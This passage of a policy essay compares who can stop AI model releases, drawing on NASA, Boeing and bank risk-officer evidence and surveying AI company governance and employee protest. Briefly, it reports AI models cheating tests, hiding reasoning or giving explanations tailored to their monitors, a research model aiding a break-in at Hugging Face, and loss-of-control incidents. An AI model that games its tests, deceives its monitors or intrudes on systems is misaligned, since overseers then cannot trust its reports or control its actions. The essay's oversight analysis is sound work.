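Lund had a conflict of interest because he had a duty to judge the joint but, as an executive, also wanted to satisfy an important customer. The presidential commission found that the NASA officials who made the final decision had never heard about the engineers' advice. Nobody had invited a safety representative to the discussion.

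The sociologist Diane Vaughan found in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that managers had largely followed the rules. She had begun with the view, shared by many people, that they had known about the danger and broken the rules to keep to the schedule. Hot gas had first damaged an O-ring in flight in 1981. Engineers studied the damage, judged it tolerable and recorded their reasons in formal reviews. As more shuttles returned safely, the engineers came to accept worse damage. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance", and Thiokol's own engineers had taken part in it for years.

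Her account also helps explain why the engineers lost the argument. NASA expected numbers, and the engineers' data looked inconclusive because O-rings had been damaged on a warm day as well as a cold one. A chart that included the undamaged flights would have shown the effect of cold much better. OpenAI's testers were at a similar disadvantage with the flattering GPT-4o update.

The two explanations call for different remedies. If managers knowingly broke rules, an officer with the power to enforce them could have stopped the launch. If Vaughan is right, a safety officer who had sat through the same reviews might well have approved it. In that case, NASA would have needed someone who had not grown used to the damage, and a rule to delay launches when the evidence was doubtful.

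### Columbia

In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam hit the wing of the shuttle Columbia during launch. Engineers tried three times to get photographs of the wing in orbit, but managers did not pursue the requests. On 1 February, hot gas entered the damaged wing during re-entry and destroyed the shuttle, killing its crew of seven.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, to whose report Vaughan contributed, found that NASA had come to accept foam strikes much as it had accepted O-ring damage. Managers had also expected engineers to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, when managers should have had to show that it was safe. It was hard for safety staff to object because the shuttle programme funded them.

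The board called for an independent technical authority that would control the technical requirements and decide on every exception to them. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. NASA set up a central group of engineers to investigate problems across the agency, and gave its chief engineer the new authority. It later divided this authority among engineering, safety and medical officers outside the programmes' chain of command. A manager who disagrees with one of them has to take the dispute to a higher level, up to the head of NASA if necessary.

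The new arrangement was publicly tested in 2006, when NASA's chief engineer and chief safety officer both recorded a "no-go" for the July shuttle launch because of the remaining foam problems. Michael Griffin, the head of NASA, overruled them, and the shuttle returned safely. They did not appeal, because the crew could have sheltered on the International Space Station if foam had damaged the shuttle.

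One safe flight does not prove that Griffin was right, since Challenger had also flown safely with bad joints on earlier flights. But the objection, from named officials, had reached Griffin before he made his decision, and he had to defend that decision in public. NASA had given its safety officers a much stronger voice, though the final decision was still Griffin's.

NASA applies a stricter idea of independence to software whose failure could kill astronauts. According to *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), the people who check this software do their own technical work and have separate managers and a separate budget. OpenAI's safety teams, which report to the vice president of research and safety, would not meet the requirement for separate managers.

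### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has too few engineers to check every part of a new aircraft, so it lets some of the manufacturer's employees certify parts on its behalf. These employees know the design well, but the manufacturer pays them. At Boeing, they once reported directly to the FAA, but from 2009 they worked in a unit that Boeing managed.

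Boeing surveyed these employees in November 2016, while it was seeking approval for the 737 MAX. A congressional committee later published the results. Of those who responded, 39% perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

The survey does not show that pressure caused the crashes, and people may disagree about what counts as undue pressure. But these employees had formal authority from the government, which no safety team at an AI company has, and many still felt pressure from their employer. The committee also found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own specialists after Boeing objected, so moving the decision outside the company would not have been enough to remove the company's influence. In 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve the people manufacturers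 choose for this work and introduced penalties for supervisors who interfere with them.

### Risk officers in banks

Accident investigations cover one failure at a time, and investigators know the outcome before they start. Banks allow a broader comparison, because the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008 hit many of them at once. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 large American bank holding companies with 78% of the banking system's assets. They combined six measures into an index of how strong and independent each bank's risk management was:

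- whether the bank had a chief risk officer
- whether that officer was an executive
- whether the officer was among the five best-paid executives
- how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had experience in finance
- whether that committee met more often than average

Their main outcome was "tail risk", the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. It averaged 4.7%. From 1995 to 2010, a rise of one standard deviation in the index was associated with 5.4% lower tail risk the following year. When Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank only with itself over time, the figure was 13.2%. A 13.2% reduction would lower the average fall on these days from 4.7% to about 4.1%, a useful but modest change.

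The differences were larger during the crisis. Banks whose index was one standard deviation higher before the crisis had 10.6% lower tail risk, and their return on assets was higher by 89% of the average. The two economists urged caution about these figures because the crisis comparison cannot control for lasting, unmeasured differences between banks.

Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, asked whether it mattered who a bank's risk officer reported to. They knew the reporting line at 85 American banks, whose shares lost an average of 26% from July 2007 to the end of 2008.

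| Risk officer reports to | Banks | Estimated difference in share return, compared with banks in neither group |
|---|---|---|
| The board | 7 | 24 percentage points better |
| The chief executive | 6 | 28 percentage points worse |

The 52-point gap is very large, but it is based on only 13 banks, and one or two unusual ones could have changed it substantially. In the larger sample of 372 banks, having a risk officer on the executive board made no significant difference. Banks with a risk committee had worse returns unless the committee met often. Aebi and colleagues estimate that a committee had to meet about seven times a year to offset this disadvantage.

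### Why the safer banks may have been safer anyway

A cautious bank may both hire a powerful risk officer and avoid risky loans, in which case the officer would be a sign of the bank's caution and not its cause. Ellul and Yerramilli found some evidence for this. Banks that suffered most in the 1998 Russian financial crisis had weaker risk management in later years, and did not strengthen it more than other banks did. They seem to have kept their habits despite their losses.

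To separate the officer's effect from that of the bank's attitude to risk, the two economists predicted each bank's index from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened their controls between 1998 and 2000. A bank's own attitude to risk should have little influence on what its peers did. The association with lower tail risk remained, so changes in banks' attitudes to risk probably don't explain all of it. Aebi and colleagues reported that they found no comparable method for their data.

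Neither study measured whether the risk officer could veto anything. Ellul and Yerramilli measured the officer's standing and the board's attention. The officer's relative pay, tested separately, had no significant link with tail risk when they compared each bank with itself over time. A bank can also appoint a chief risk officer without giving the officer much power. Only 40% of the banks in their sample had a chief risk officer in 1994, and all of them did by 2008, when the banking system nearly collapsed.

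The banking evidence therefore gives AI companies some reason to let a safety officer report to the board and to have directors meet often enough to use the reports. It includes little about vetoes. It also concerns losses to banks and their shareholders, whereas a dangerous AI model may mostly hurt other people. A risk officer who warns that a loan will lose money has an easier case to make to shareholders than a safety officer who warns that a profitable model will harm strangers.

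Another difficulty is that a company may have to support an unpopular officer for years before anything happens to justify the expense. Ellul and Yerramilli found that strong risk management was associated with higher share returns only in the crisis years, and Aebi and colleagues warned that it might reduce a bank's performance in normal times.

### The three lines model

Banks and many other companies manage risk using the "three lines" model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors promotes. The first line is the managers who run the business and are responsible for its risks. The second is specialists in risk and compliance, who advise the managers, monitor them and challenge their decisions. The third is internal audit, which checks the other two and reports to the board.

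At Tarn, Marek's product team would be the first line and Ines's safety testers the second. An auditor, Sofia, would check whether Marek had reported all the dangerous doses and whether Ines had tested for them properly. Sofia would take her findings to the directors without needing the chief executive's permission.

The model gives each group a clear job, but it doesn't by itself give Ines or Sofia a veto or guarantee that anyone will listen to them. In 2013 a British parliamentary commission concluded that the model had given banks "a wholly misplaced sense of security" before the financial crisis. Staff in the second and third lines had lacked the status to challenge the people who brought in the money.

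### The European and American rules

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, borrows heavily from this model. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. They agree to divide responsibility for the most serious risks into four parts: oversight by a committee of the board, ownership by the executives who run the business, support and monitoring by someone such as a chief risk officer, and assurance by internal or outside auditors.

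The executive in charge of support and monitoring may not also run research or product development. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, could therefore hardly fill this role while he is also its chief science officer, but the company can assign the role to someone else. The rule directly addresses the conflict of interest, but it requires the executive to monitor without giving them the right to block a release.

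Companies that sign the code promise not to release a model unless they find its risks acceptable, and they make that judgement themselves. The AI Act separately lets the European Commission make a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but companies do not need the Commission's approval before releasing one.

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. It also protects employees who report serious dangers, and large developers must provide an anonymous channel for these reports. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation, but the law gives no one the power to stop a release.

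The state can also sue after something has gone wrong. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported in November 2026 that California had sued OpenAI, citing 80 incidents that the state said showed a loss of control. A lawsuit may make the next chief executive more careful, but it comes too late to prevent the release in dispute.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Reuters reported. Minimum standards for their internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies may have to choose auditors before they know the standards.

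The accord could matter most at SpaceX, because xAI's safety team was very small for most of 2025. But the commitments are voluntary, and the reported terms don't let a safety team or an auditor stop a release. An auditor may also find that a company followed all its procedures even though the model it released was dangerous.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to give outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to Anthropic, and Sam Altman promised the same at OpenAI. On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced four partners and presented the work partly as a way to meet its commitments under the White House Accord.

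| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; OpenAI can withhold some information |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | One training run, a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for faults such as deception | Six weeks; no published results about internal-only models |
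| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out how Transluce can escalate disputes with OpenAI over access or redactions. Transluce first goes to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the board's Safety and Security Committee. If that fails, it can approach the committee directly. But OpenAI decides whether to grant any extra access, and Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

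Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI beyond computing, equipment and office space, and OpenAI's protocols provide for disclosing conflicts of interest and for cool-off periods. These rules are less one-sided than critics sometimes suggest, but OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who take part and can screen them for conflicts. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected to OpenAI's control over who assesses it and whom they can interview.

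Goodfire has a more obvious problem. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined, which counts in its favour, but an assessor that might sell itself to the company it assesses has a reason to stay on good terms with that company.

The assessors' access to employees has drawn the most complaints. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that when employees without prior approval contact Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Staff had discussed GPT-4o's flattery on Slack, so an assessor with only the formal documents could have missed their clearest warning.

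OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Three safety researchers whom it had recently dismissed were unconvinced and said the terms made it easy for the company to hide things, according to thezvi. They had worked closely on an earlier outside investigation and knew how such access worked in practice, though they may resent OpenAI.

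That investigation followed the break-in at Hugging Face. Mother Jones reported that three outside researchers had six days on site and so much material that they had AI agents do much of the analysis. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers, said the agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. Four months is much better than six days, even with restrictions.

Publication terms have improved as well. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post. Under Apollo's agreement, OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information but cannot remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent evidence before publishing what employees say, but it can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors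 publish them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). This delay is sensible for a security flaw, but customers could be using a model before they learn what the assessors found.

Under the most promising term, which has received less attention, Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee. Unlike the outside directors in 2023, who relied on management for information, the committee will get technical evidence that the chief executive has not edited.

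The assessors can only investigate and report. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that outside assessments help inform its decisions about deployment, which describes an advisory role. thezvi pointed out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. A second Transluce assessment, planned for early 2027, is supposed to include information about how test results affect releases, which would bring outsiders much closer to the decision.

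### Amodei's proposals

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) calls for laws that go further. Leading AI companies would have to assess their models' risks, allow outside testing and accept evaluators on their premises. The government could block risky training, and companies would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

Amodei's proposal would then give the government the power to stop training rather than public release. This focus makes sense if the greatest danger comes from models that companies use internally to speed up AI research, since a check at launch would come too late. The evaluators would still only test and report. Amodei opposes a general pause, and his proposals have no force unless legislators adopt them.

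Whoever has the power to stop something must also be willing to use it. Switzerland's financial regulator had broad powers over the bank Credit Suisse and had raised concerns for years. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that the regulator never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023.

### Four tests of a claimed power

*Who Can Say No?* offers a way to compare such arrangements. When a company or government says that somebody can stop a dangerous system, Rosenbacke and colleagues want the answer to include four things:

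1. The name of a person who owns the decision. A committee or a job title is not enough.
2. The date when the arrangement took effect or will do so.
3. A number that outsiders can measure, such as how many decisions changed after someone challenged them.
4. A stop that someone has used or tested under independent observation, or an admission that this has not happened.

| Arrangement | Person | Date | Number | Stop |
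|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Assigns duties to posts | July 2025 | None required on challenges | None in the code; the Commission has a separate power |
| Senate Bill 53 | None | January 2026 | Incident reports, but not challenges to releases | None |
| White House Accord | None announced | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | May follow from the January standards | None announced |
| OpenAI's assessors | None; a board committee hears disputes | December 2026 for Transluce | Transluce will report which requests OpenAI declined | None |
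| Amodei's proposals | None | None until a law passes | A wait of 60 to 90 days | Over training, untested |

All five fail the first test, and none includes a stop mechanism that anyone has tried. NASA's 2006 dispute does much better because the public knew who objected, who overruled them and when. OpenAI showed that it could stop a release when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, but it did not name the person who decided.

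The tests measure how easily outsiders can check a claim, not whether the arrangement works. A company could pass all four by appointing a timid officer who once stopped a product nobody wanted. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that the number of stops doesn't show how good the supervision is, since many stops may mean either alert supervision or careless earlier work. They also concede that no theory they cite proves their measures would work.

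Their preferred design would place a supervisor inside each company who is financed by a common fund and does not have to report to the chief executive. The supervisor could stop only actions on a short, published list, such as releasing a model above a stated level of capability. A contract could create this power before any law did. Boeing's experience suggests that who pays and promotes the supervisor would matter as much as how the contract is worded.

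### What a veto would cost

A supervisor has good reason to refuse too often, because they will get the blame if they approve a model that causes a disaster, while few people will notice if a useful model arrives six months late. Rosenbacke and colleagues mention the surgeon who keeps a low death rate by turning away the sickest patients. Vetoing a model that is good at hacking, for example, could also delay people who want to use it to find and repair security flaws.

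Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with stronger risk management had a higher return on assets from 1995 to 2010, so caution did not obviously make them less profitable. But those banks' risk officers did not necessarily have vetoes, and better-run banks may have had both better risk officers and higher profits.

Outside vetoes could also protect the largest companies from competition. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. If a review cost $5 million and took 75 days, a start-up with $20 million in the bank would spend a quarter of its money on the review and might have nothing to sell while it waited. Anthropic takes in that much in about 40 minutes, at its average revenue for the third quarter of 2026.

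Legislators can reduce this problem by exempting small companies. California, for example, reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. But small companies may also release dangerous products. Character.AI was a start-up when it launched the chatbots that families later blamed for their children's deaths. A threshold based on what a model can do would cover a small company with a dangerous model, but someone would have to test the model first.

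A power to delay a release would be less disruptive than a permanent veto. The supervisor could hold a release for a fixed number of days and publish the reasons, and a named executive would have to answer them before launching. The executive could still go ahead, as Griffin did in 2006 despite the two objections, but could not later claim that nobody had objected.

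## Founder-led firms and large laboratories compared

Nobody at Meta or SpaceX can dismiss the founder against his will. By contrast, when Michael Griffin overruled NASA's chief engineer and chief safety officer in 2006, he worked for a president who could dismiss him. Even so, large laboratories with hired managers are not always more careful than founders about releasing AI. Google's managers launched Bard after two reviewers advised against it, and Anthropic's founders withheld Mythos Preview although their own policy did not require them to.

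### Six companies on the same points

The entries below give each company's latest known arrangements, except the one for Character.AI, which covers its launch in 2022, when its founders still ran the company.

| Company | Who appoints the safety reviewer | Who can overrule the reviewer | Who holds the votes | Review before the final decision | Decider's commercial interest | Has it stopped a release? |
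|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The chief executive or a delegate appoints the Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive; the board can then reverse the decision | A nonprofit foundation appoints the directors | Testers, then the advisory group | Growth and a planned share sale | Yes, GPT-6.1 Astra |
| Anthropic | Not stated for the Responsible Scaling Officer | Nobody on paper, since the officer and chief executive decide jointly | Seven founders have 50.1% on general matters; a trust elects most directors | Specialists, then internal critics | Founders' shares, worth billions | Yes, Mythos Preview was withheld from the public for months |
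| Google | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin have about half between them | Testers, then a launch forum | Search advertising, competition with OpenAI | Yes, LaMDA until 2023 and Gemini 4 Argon in 2026 |
| Meta | Managers who answer to Mark Zuckerberg | Zuckerberg | Zuckerberg has about 61% | Product and research teams, then a leadership team; automated checks for most features | Zuckerberg's 13.5% stake | No model known; it suspended teenagers' AI characters after launch |
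| xAI | Not stated | Elon Musk | Musk has about 82% at its parent, SpaceX | No named reviewer | Musk's stake, growth of Grok | None known; it restricted Grok after launch |
| Character.AI | No reviewer known | The founders | Not disclosed | None known | A start-up's need for users and investors | None known; it restricted teenagers three years later |

The last column is the hardest to fill in fairly, because a company may never have meant to release a model it uses only internally. In August 2026 Anthropic described "Model 2", which its staff used heavily for coding and generating data but which it had no plans to release. The company told Axios (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026) that it routinely trains exploratory versions it does not intend to release. OpenAI said much the same about the research model that helped to break into Hugging Face,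 according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). Counting such models as stopped releases would make both companies look more cautious than they are.

### Large companies with founders in charge

Some AI companies have features of both small, founder-led firms and large laboratories. Meta has tens of thousands of employees, but Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes. xAI had a tiny safety team for most of 2025, but it now belongs to SpaceX, a listed company. Anthropic's founders have firm control, but they have set up the written policies, committees and reporting duties of a much older corporation. Sam Altman co-founded OpenAI and runs it without controlling its votes, though his staff's threat to leave helped get him reinstated in 2023.

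Google has a hired chief executive, but its founders are still involved. In February 2025, co-founder Sergey Brin sent AI staff a memo telling them to "turbocharge" their efforts and stop "building nanny products", according to NBC Los Angeles' *AI research takes a backseat to profits*. Google has not disclosed any formal role for him in approving releases, but staff who review products could still reasonably take the memo as a sign of what one of the company's most powerful shareholders wanted.

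Comparing companies that share one feature helps separate the effects of size from those of founder control. Google and Meta are both enormous, but only Meta's founder runs the company. At both, specialists recorded a danger before launch and people with more authority went ahead. Founders control both Anthropic and xAI, yet Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public for months, while X left Grok's image editing open to paying users after the abuse was widely known.

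Size seems to affect mostly whether anyone is assigned to notice problems, while founder control affects whether that person can appeal to anyone besides the founder. Neither determines what the person at the top wants. The companies in each pair also differ in their products and competitors, so the comparisons are suggestive at best.

### Scores for twelve safety frameworks

In a larger comparison, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A score of 0% means that a company did not mention the practice, 50% that it covered the practice moderately well with important gaps, and 100% that it met the highest possible standard. One or two researchers scored each framework, and two others then checked the scores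 for consistency.

The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups, of which governance is the most relevant to release decisions. It covers who makes decisions, who advises and challenges the decision-makers, audits, board oversight, the company's attitude to risk, and openness. The last two columns below are not part of SaferAI's study.

| Company | Governance score | Founder is chief executive | More than about 20,000 employees |
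|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | Yes | No |
| G42 | 38% | No | Yes |
| OpenAI | 35% | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | 25% | No | Yes |
| NVIDIA | 23% | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | 21% | No | Yes |
| Naver | 18% | No | No |
| xAI | 16% | Yes | No |
| Meta | 15% | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind (as part of Google) | 12% | No | Yes |
| Magic | 10% | Yes | No |
| Cohere | 7% | Yes | No |

Only Anthropic described an executive risk officer in any detail, and it scored 75% on that criterion. G42 (an Abu Dhabi technology group), Microsoft and Cohere scored 25% for mentioning similar posts, and the other eight companies scored zero. G42 was the only company with a full management committee for AI risk. Seven companies did not mention internal audit.

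Good governance seems achievable for the industry despite these low scores. A company that copied the best provision on each governance criterion from its competitors would score 75%, almost four times the median of 20%. SaferAI suggests that companies could borrow governance practices from banks or airlines, whereas methods for measuring some of the risks of AI may not exist yet.

The scores are based on companies' documents rather than their conduct. SaferAI gave OpenAI 90% for having an advisory committee, although the chief executive can launch a model without hearing from it. xAI promised to share test results but released Grok 4 without a model card. Google scored 12% for governance but has withheld more than one model. A score may also be too low because a company has strict internal rules that it never publishes.

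Some of the documents have changed too. In its February 2025 draft, xAI committed to having outsiders attack its safeguards to find weaknesses. By August, it said only that it "may" give outside testers unredacted versions of its publications. Google lost marks when it replaced its three named councils with an unnamed "governance function". Anthropic's 49% score is for the policy it replaced in February 2026.

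### Does size or founder control predict the scores?

Average governance scores are almost the same for founder-led and other companies, and for large and small ones. Of the twelve companies, the seven with a founder as chief executive average 22%, and the five with a hired one average 23%. The six largest and the six smallest both average about 22%. Scores vary far more within each group than between groups, and the founder-led companies include both the highest score and the lowest.

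Even this null result is sensitive to how single companies are treated, and one debatable decision can reverse the ranking. There is good reason to exclude G42, because SaferAI helped write its framework, and excluding it lowers the average for hired chief executives to 19%. Google DeepMind could count as founder-led, because Demis Hassabis co-founded the laboratory and still runs it. Reclassifying it while keeping G42 in the sample would put the hired executives almost five points ahead.

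Founders' votes might matter more than their job titles. Founders hold about half the votes or more at Google, Meta and SpaceX, and SaferAI scored the frameworks of Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI at 12%, 15% and 16%. Anthropic does not fit this apparent pattern, though its founders secured 50.1% of the general votes in the 2026 share structure, after SaferAI had scored its policy.

A sample of twelve companies is too small to detect anything but a very large effect. Given how widely the scores vary, two groups of six would have to differ by roughly 16 points before a standard statistical test could distinguish the gap from chance. The sample is also selective, because it includes only companies that kept a promise to publish a framework. Six others made the same promise but had published nothing, and a founder's dislike of written rules could be one reason.

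More recent grades lead to a similar conclusion. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, asked seven outside experts to grade nine companies on evidence up to 3 June 2026. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) gave Anthropic a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C- and Meta a D+ for governance and accountability, which includes company structure and the treatment of whistleblowers. xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral, all run by their founders, failed. xAI had not answered the institute's questionnaire, and the weakest companies' grades often reflected a lack of evidence.

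The experts criticised OpenAI because its leadership can override the Safety Advisory Group, and Google because outsiders cannot tell which body could halt a deployment independently of the executives. They also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned earlier promises to pause. These companies differ greatly in size and in how much power their founders have, but they compete with each other, so competition explains the retreat better than either of those differences.

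### What older research on organisations suggests

The American sociologist Peter Blau studied 53 state employment agencies and reported in 1970 that larger ones had more divisions, more kinds of job and more levels of management. Each additional group of employees added less of this complexity than the one before. At about the same time, researchers at Aston University measured the structure of 52 organisations in the English Midlands, including factories, shops and public services. Larger organisations tended to have more specialised jobs and written procedures, and the correlation was strong (about 0.69, where 1 is a perfect match).

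The Aston researchers found a much weaker connection between size and how far up the hierarchy people made decisions. Authority was more concentrated in organisations that depended on a parent company or another outside body. These results suggest that a large AI company will have more reviewers and longer manuals, but not that its reviewers will have more power. Meta fits this well. DeepMind's failure to win independence from Google also fits, since Google owned and funded it.

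The link between size and formal rules fits Anthropic and OpenAI less well, because they have a small fraction of Google's staff but have published more detailed rules about who decides on a release. The Aston team, however, studied the procedures organisations used internally. A safety framework is written partly for regulators, critics and possible recruits, and a young company that wants their trust has a reason to publish more than its size would suggest.

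The best-known research on founders is by Noam Wasserman, an American management scholar. Among 212 American start-ups, he found that half the founders were no longer chief executive after three years and fewer than a quarter led their company to a stock market listing. Most founders had needed investors' money, and investors often wanted somebody else in charge. In a 2017 study of more than 6,000 start-ups, he found that a founder controlling the board and a founder serving as chief executive were each associated with a valuation about 17% to 22% lower.

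Wasserman described founders' choice between wealth and control as one between being rich and being king. Many founders who keep control do seem to give up some wealth, which gives some support to Anthropic's argument that founders with control can put a mission before money. But a founder may want control for its own sake. The trade-off also looks different at the leading AI companies, where investors have been so eager that Musk and Anthropic's founders got enormous sums and kept their power. Wasserman measured what companies were worth, so his results are not direct evidence of whether their products were safe.

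### Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines

Ilya Sutskever, who was involved in the dispute over Altman's dismissal from OpenAI, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024 and now runs it. To protect itself from commercial pressure, the company said at the outset that it would sell nothing until it had built a safe system far more intelligent than people. Sutskever later suggested that this plan might change. If the company keeps to the plan, its important decisions for years will be about training and internal use, and outsiders will see very little of them.

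Mira Murati founded Thinking Machines in 2025. According to press reports that year, her vote on its board outweighed all the other directors' votes combined. At OpenAI, she had sent a model for review after Altman told her this was unnecessary. If an executive at Thinking Machines did the same and Murati objected, the other directors could not overrule her.

Neither company has said publicly who approves a release or whether anyone could veto it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025) lists twelve companies with published frameworks, and neither is among them. As far as outsiders can tell, both companies are examples of what Weber called the authority of a person, since their founders' views on safety are better known than their rules.

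### Leaving and speaking up

At all these companies, most employees have no authority to decide whether a system is released. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), Albert Hirschman wrote that when an organisation gets worse, its members can leave, which he called exit, or complain and try to change it, which he called voice.

People who can easily leave have less reason to complain, and those who care most about quality may leave first, depriving the organisation of its best critics. But managers can ignore complaints from people who have nowhere else to go, so complaints have the most influence when the people making them might really leave. Loyalty helps by keeping critics inside long enough to be heard.

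Hirschman also noticed that nobody can fully leave a public evil. An official who resigns over a war still lives in the country fighting it. Similarly, resigning does not protect a researcher who believes that AI could kill everyone. This gives the researcher a reason to stay as long as they think they have any influence, and an excuse to stay after they have lost it.

On 28 July 2026, employees of several AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They wrote that each company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" down (quoted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*). A copy of the list saved that day has 1,134 signatures, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and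 62 from Meta (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). Willison (2026) noted that the total later reached 1,324 and that Sutskever was among the signers.

The letter is an odd example of voice, because many signers already had power, including Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief science officer Jared Kaplan, and Mark Chen, who oversees research at OpenAI. It also contained no demands on their employers. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signers, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". Yet 267 people, almost a quarter of the first day's signers, withheld their names. If that many wanted anonymity when signing a letter their own executives had endorsed, staff are likely to be much more careful about opposing a particular launch.

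Roughly 10% of Anthropic's employees signed, compared with about 0.1% at Google. This gap is not a reliable measure of how much more worried Anthropic's staff are, because most Google employees do not build AI models, and it is easier to sign when the chief executive has signed.

Earlier in 2026, nearly a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI took a greater risk by signing a letter that urged their companies to resist military pressure to loosen restrictions on AI. They were asking their employers to forgo something the companies might want. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reported that both companies were negotiating over an arrangement that Anthropic had rejected.

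How safely people can speak up varies between companies. Anthropic and OpenAI were the only two of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index that had published a whistleblowing policy. Reviewers thought Meta had a reasonable policy on paper but undermined it by enforcing an agreement not to criticise the company.

Some people have left instead. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026, about two weeks before the company dropped its promise to pause. He wrote that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). He did not say exactly why he was leaving, so the timing is only weak evidence that the two events were connected.

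Jacob Coxon tried both methods, signing the July letter while at Anthropic and resigning six weeks later. PBS reported his complaint that Anthropic and OpenAI were more focused on beating each other and their foreign competitors than on safety. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, publicly replied that "Jacob is correct here", according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Coxon's resignation drew attention to the warning, and Hubinger's support from inside the company made it harder to dismiss as a former employee's grievance, but neither man could stop a release this way.

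The OpenAI and Anthropic employees who spoke anonymously to Mills of Axios in November went to the press instead. According to Daily Sabah, their two main technical fears about unreleased models were that training that rewards a model for passing tests can teach it to cheat, and that the most advanced models increasingly hide their reasoning or give explanations designed to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some employees thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

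Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models* reported that staff also thought executives had become "out of touch" with the severity of the risks and might choose profits over safety. According to Fortune (2026), executives have tended to deny that safety and capability inherently conflict, a reply that Dahrendorf would have expected to make the dispute worse.

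OpenAI responded that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow releases, and Anthropic responded that it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models*. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reported that Anthropic had also delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to strengthen security. These accounts do not show that employees' complaints caused the delay. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, said that Americans deserved to hear from the employees directly, which would give staff an audience outside their managers' control.

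The most effective protest by AI employees so far is the letter that more than 750 OpenAI employees signed in 2023. They threatened to leave together, Microsoft had offered them jobs, and the directors could meet their demands by resigning and bringing back Altman and Brockman. Employees who oppose a release have a harder task because they disagree about whether to repair the models or stop training them, and the companies most eager to hire them are building similar models.
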